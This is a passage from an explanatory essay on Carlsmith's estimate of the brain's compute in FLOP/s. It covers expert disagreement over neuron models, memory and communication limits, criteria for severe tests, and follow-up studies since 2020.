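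Carlsmith noticed that some experts start with a simple model that has worked and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others start with the full complexity of the biology and ask for evidence that a model can leave any of it out. Neuroscientists know so little about how the brain processes information that neither group is likely to get the evidence it asks for.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador believes that integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, are enough to capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. He accepts that chemical signals that affect many cells at once may be very important, but expects them to add little computation. He also doubts that major components of the brain remain undiscovered. Chris Eliasmith's large brain simulations provide practical evidence for simple models. They use integrate-and-fire neurons, usually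 with one-millisecond steps, and can recognise numbers and predict sequences of them.

Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project, thought such simple neurons were unlikely to be enough. He recommended using the most conservative estimates of compute until researchers know how much they can simplify. De Schutter said that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and are closer to "the way we do things". Marder warned that researchers tend to model fast and slow processes separately, partly because of the limits of experiments and computers, even though these processes interact in a living nervous system. A model that had to update its slow variables as often as its fast ones could need much more compute.

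Experts also draw opposite conclusions from evolution, though neither side's argument yields an estimate in FLOPs. De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, and that there are good reasons for what it has added. Two other experts thought the earliest neurons probably did something very simple, and that evolution was more likely to recombine simple parts than to build elaborate computation into each one. They added that human neurons do not look very different from those of simple animals.

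Much of the disagreement over neuron models makes little difference to Carlsmith's range. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond. Izhikevich wrote that modellers should avoid this type "by all means", because it cannot reproduce basic properties of cortical neurons, but his own model takes only 13. Even modelling every neuron with Hodgkin-Huxley would take about 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of the range. Zador and someone who insists on Hodgkin-Huxley neurons could therefore agree that 1e17 is enough for firing decisions. An estimate has to exceed that only if the brain's tasks depend on something that needs more computation, such as detailed dendrites, complex molecular processes or updates at every synapse in every time step.

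Carlsmith distinguishes how to do neuroscience from how to predict its results. A neuroscientist may have good reason to study a mechanism before leaving it out of a model, but someone who needs an estimate today has to guess what that research will find. Being unable to rule out a mechanism is not a reason to expect it to matter.

Counting experts on each side would not settle the disagreement. Carlsmith says his way of finding interviewees probably favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates, and he recommends a more representative survey. Many of the experts also said that opinions on this subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, training or a wish for their research to be important.

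#### Easy to model or easy to measure

Larson warned against generalizing to all circuits from those where simple models have worked. Researchers may have succeeded with the easiest circuits first, and the rest may remain unmodelled because simple models fail on them. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published.

Suppose the brain had 100 circuits and simple models were adequate for 40 of them. If researchers studied 20 circuits chosen at random, they would succeed with about eight. The other 12 would look like unfinished work, and someone who read only about the successes would count eight out of eight. To estimate the true rate, researchers would need to count the failures among circuits they could measure well.

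Carlsmith replies that the successful models may come mainly from circuits that are easy to measure. Researchers can identify, record and control a circuit's inputs and outputs much more easily near the senses and muscles than deep in the cortex. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, did not think this selection effect cancelled out the evidence from the better-understood circuits.

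If measurement is the main obstacle, simple models should begin to work deeper in the brain as recordings improve, but if complexity is, they should keep failing. The compact models of V4 neurons support the first prediction. Once Cowley and colleagues had enough recordings, they could make their models far smaller with only a small loss of accuracy. But responses to still pictures are among the easier cortical responses to measure, so this result does not fully answer Larson.

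He gave the example of *C. elegans*, telling Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system. But the main obstacle there was missing data, so the failure does not show that each neuron needs a complex model. The crustacean circuit supports his warning better, because researchers have studied it closely and most models still miss its changes of rhythm. Simple models' successes are therefore real evidence, but they do not show that simple models can reproduce everything the same circuit does. It is also unclear whether modelling the missing behaviour would take many more FLOPs.

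### Whether FLOP/s is the right unit

Some writers on AI argue that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. They count each spike that reaches a synapse as a low-precision multiplication and addition, and compare the total with the speed of a graphics processor.

Critics object that a synaptic event is not equivalent to a processor operation. A processor can multiply or add whatever numbers a program gives it, while a synapse applies a noisy function to a limited range of inputs. Many synaptic events may also be unnecessary, since engineers can often remove much of an artificial network without greatly changing what it does.

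Defenders of the comparison reply that engineers rate processors just as generously. A badly written program may waste most of a processor's operations, and even a good one may spend many of them multiplying by zero, but the processor's rated speed stays the same. Defenders also point out that AI hardware has moved from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit, 8-bit and lower precision, which makes it more like the brain.

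Two machines that both perform 1e15 operations per second may need very different amounts of hardware, depending on the precision of those operations. A chip designer can fit about seven 8-bit multipliers in the space of one 32-bit multiplier.

Analogue computation makes the conversion harder still. Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar's observation that an analogue circuit can add two numbers with a single wire, because currents flowing into it add up. Currents entering a neuron add up in a similar way, while a digital simulation needs a FLOP for each addition. Rosa Cao, another expert he consulted, noted that digital computers are fast and reliable because they ignore most of what happens inside them physically. For example, a transistor's voltage only has to be above or below a threshold. If more of a neuron's physical detail affects its output, a digital computer may need many FLOPs to reproduce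 something the brain does with very few resources.

#### Simulation cost and useful computation

The disagreement is over whether the number of operations needed to simulate a process equals the number the process itself performs. The two can differ, since simulating the 6502's transistors took far more operations than the chip itself performed.

To show that some number of FLOP/s is sufficient, it is enough to measure the FLOP/s used by a simulation that works. Showing that the brain is nearly as efficient as any thinking machine could be requires much more evidence, because the brain might be close to the physical limit for the particular operations it performs while a different method could do the same tasks with far fewer operations.

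This is also the main argument for treating the brain's compute as an upper bound on what a mature AI system would need to run. If engineers found nothing better, they could copy the brain's method, and a neuron's role in that method may be much simpler than its physics. Similarly, a detailed physical model of a transistor has dozens of parameters, but someone simulating a digital chip can usually treat each transistor as a switch.

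One objection is that evolution has tuned the brain in ways that engineers may take a long time to rediscover. That could delay an efficient AI system but would not change how much compute the system needed once built. A stronger objection is that the brain's way of computing may suit neurons better than silicon, in which case a digital copy would need more operations than we would estimate by counting synaptic events.

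The stronger objection matters most for the lowest estimates. An upper bound has to cover everything a working copy would need. Allowing one FLOP per spike at a synapse gives 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s, but this covers only the simplest account of what a synapse does, so the range may be a good guess at the true requirement but is not a safe upper bound.

#### Memory and communication

FLOP/s also doesn't measure other resources, such as memory, which Carlsmith assumes are available in adequate amounts. Ten V100 graphics processors provide 1e15 FLOP/s. Each has about 3e10 bytes of memory, so if every synapse stores one byte, the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses would require about 3,000 to 30,000 processors. Some estimates he cites are as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse, which would reduce the number to about 100 to 1,000, still at least ten times as many as 1e15 FLOP/s requires.

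Paul Christiano roughly estimates that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. A single V100 can move 1e12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3e11 to and from other chips, so it exceeds the brain in communication, although it has far less memory.

Engineers can sometimes use extra computation to save memory. Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of his simulated brain, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. With more memory, the same simulation would have needed fewer operations.

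### What makes a test severe

A test is severe if a wrong estimate would probably fail it. For a comparison between a brain and an artificial system, this depends on four things:

- **Prediction:** someone states the expected result, and how large a mismatch would count against the estimate, before making the comparison.
- **Possible refutation:** at least one plausible result would contradict the estimate.
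- **Task share:** researchers know how much of the brain or circuit is at work.
- **Minimised model:** someone has reduced the artificial system's compute as far as possible without making it perform worse.

| Kind of test | Prediction fixed in advance | Possible refutation | Task share known | Model minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting transistors on chips | No | Yes, of the counting rule | Yes, the whole chip | Not needed |
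| Energy limits | Partly | Only of very high estimates | Yes, the whole brain | Not needed |
| Networks fitted to single neurons | No | Partly | Yes, one cell | Partly |
| Networks fitted to the retina | Partly | Partly | Yes, nearly all of it | No |
| Image classifiers and the visual cortex | No | Hardly | No | Partly |
| Simulated fly brain | Partly | Yes, for the behaviours tested | Partly | No |
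| Honeybees and an image classifier | Partly | Hardly | No | No |
| Chicks and cultured neurons | No | No | No | No |
| Language models and people | No | Partly | No | No |

These scores are judgements, and some depend on which claim is being tested. The fly simulation gets "partly" for its prediction because Collins had published his figures six years earlier but had not said what result would prove him wrong. Its task share also gets "partly" because the model included nearly the whole brain, but the feeding tests activated only a small fraction of its neurons. The chick and culture experiments score badly because their designers wanted to compare learning, not FLOP/s.

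The retina offers the best opportunity for a severe test. Moravec and Sarpeshkar published their estimates before anyone built the two networks, but neither set a limit beyond which he would give up his estimate. Carlsmith's allowance for firing decisions gives 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina, a range wide enough to include both networks. Researchers could design a better test by stating a narrower range in advance, agreeing on a standard of accuracy, and then looking for the network that meets it with the least computation.

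Even then, a high result would not be final. If the most efficient network researchers could find used far more computation than predicted, a more efficient one might still exist, as it did for the simulated pyramidal cell. Researchers could only gradually become more confident that the estimate was too low, as more teams searched for a more efficient network and failed to find one.

Researchers have few ways to measure the task share in a whole brain. People missing part of their brain can provide an upper limit, because if someone can do a task equally well after losing that part, the rest is enough for it. Carlsmith cites a 2004 study of 71 people who had undergone hemispherectomy, an operation for severe epilepsy that removes or disconnects one half of the brain's upper part. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 patients.

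This limit corrects the task share by a factor of only about two, while guesses about the share can be off by a factor of hundreds. The limit also depends on whether researchers measure capacity by neuron count or by brain mass. Someone who does a task normally without a cerebellum uses at most 20% of the usual number of neurons, but up to 90% of the usual brain mass.

### Follow-up studies since 2020

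Carlsmith ended his report with a list of studies that could reduce the uncertainty. Researchers have since carried out at least one of them and parts of several others:

- **Finding how large a network must be to fit a neuron.** Beniaguev and colleagues and then Spieler and colleagues did this. Both teams used a simulated cell, so the question is still open for living neurons.
- **Studying the best-understood circuits.** Marder suggested circuits in leeches, *C. elegans*, flies and electric fish. The 2024 fly models covered feeding, grooming and motion detection, but neither team tried to find the least compute that would work.
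- **Measuring the overlap between image classifiers and the visual cortex.** Gokce and colleagues and Feather and colleagues have done much of this work. They did not convert the overlap into FLOP/s, which would require a way to turn a similarity score into a task share.
- **Finding the smallest network that predicts the retina's spikes.** Research has mostly moved in the other direction, towards more complex models for natural scenes.

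The most ambitious proposal was to simulate a simple animal such as *C. elegans* well enough to reproduce its behaviour and neural activity in many situations, and then see how far the simulation could be simplified. Haspel and colleagues reported that nobody had completed the first step by 2023. Larson explained that a successful simulation would put a limit on how much detail the animal's nervous system requires, and that researchers could then remove detail step by step to find out what the worm can do without.
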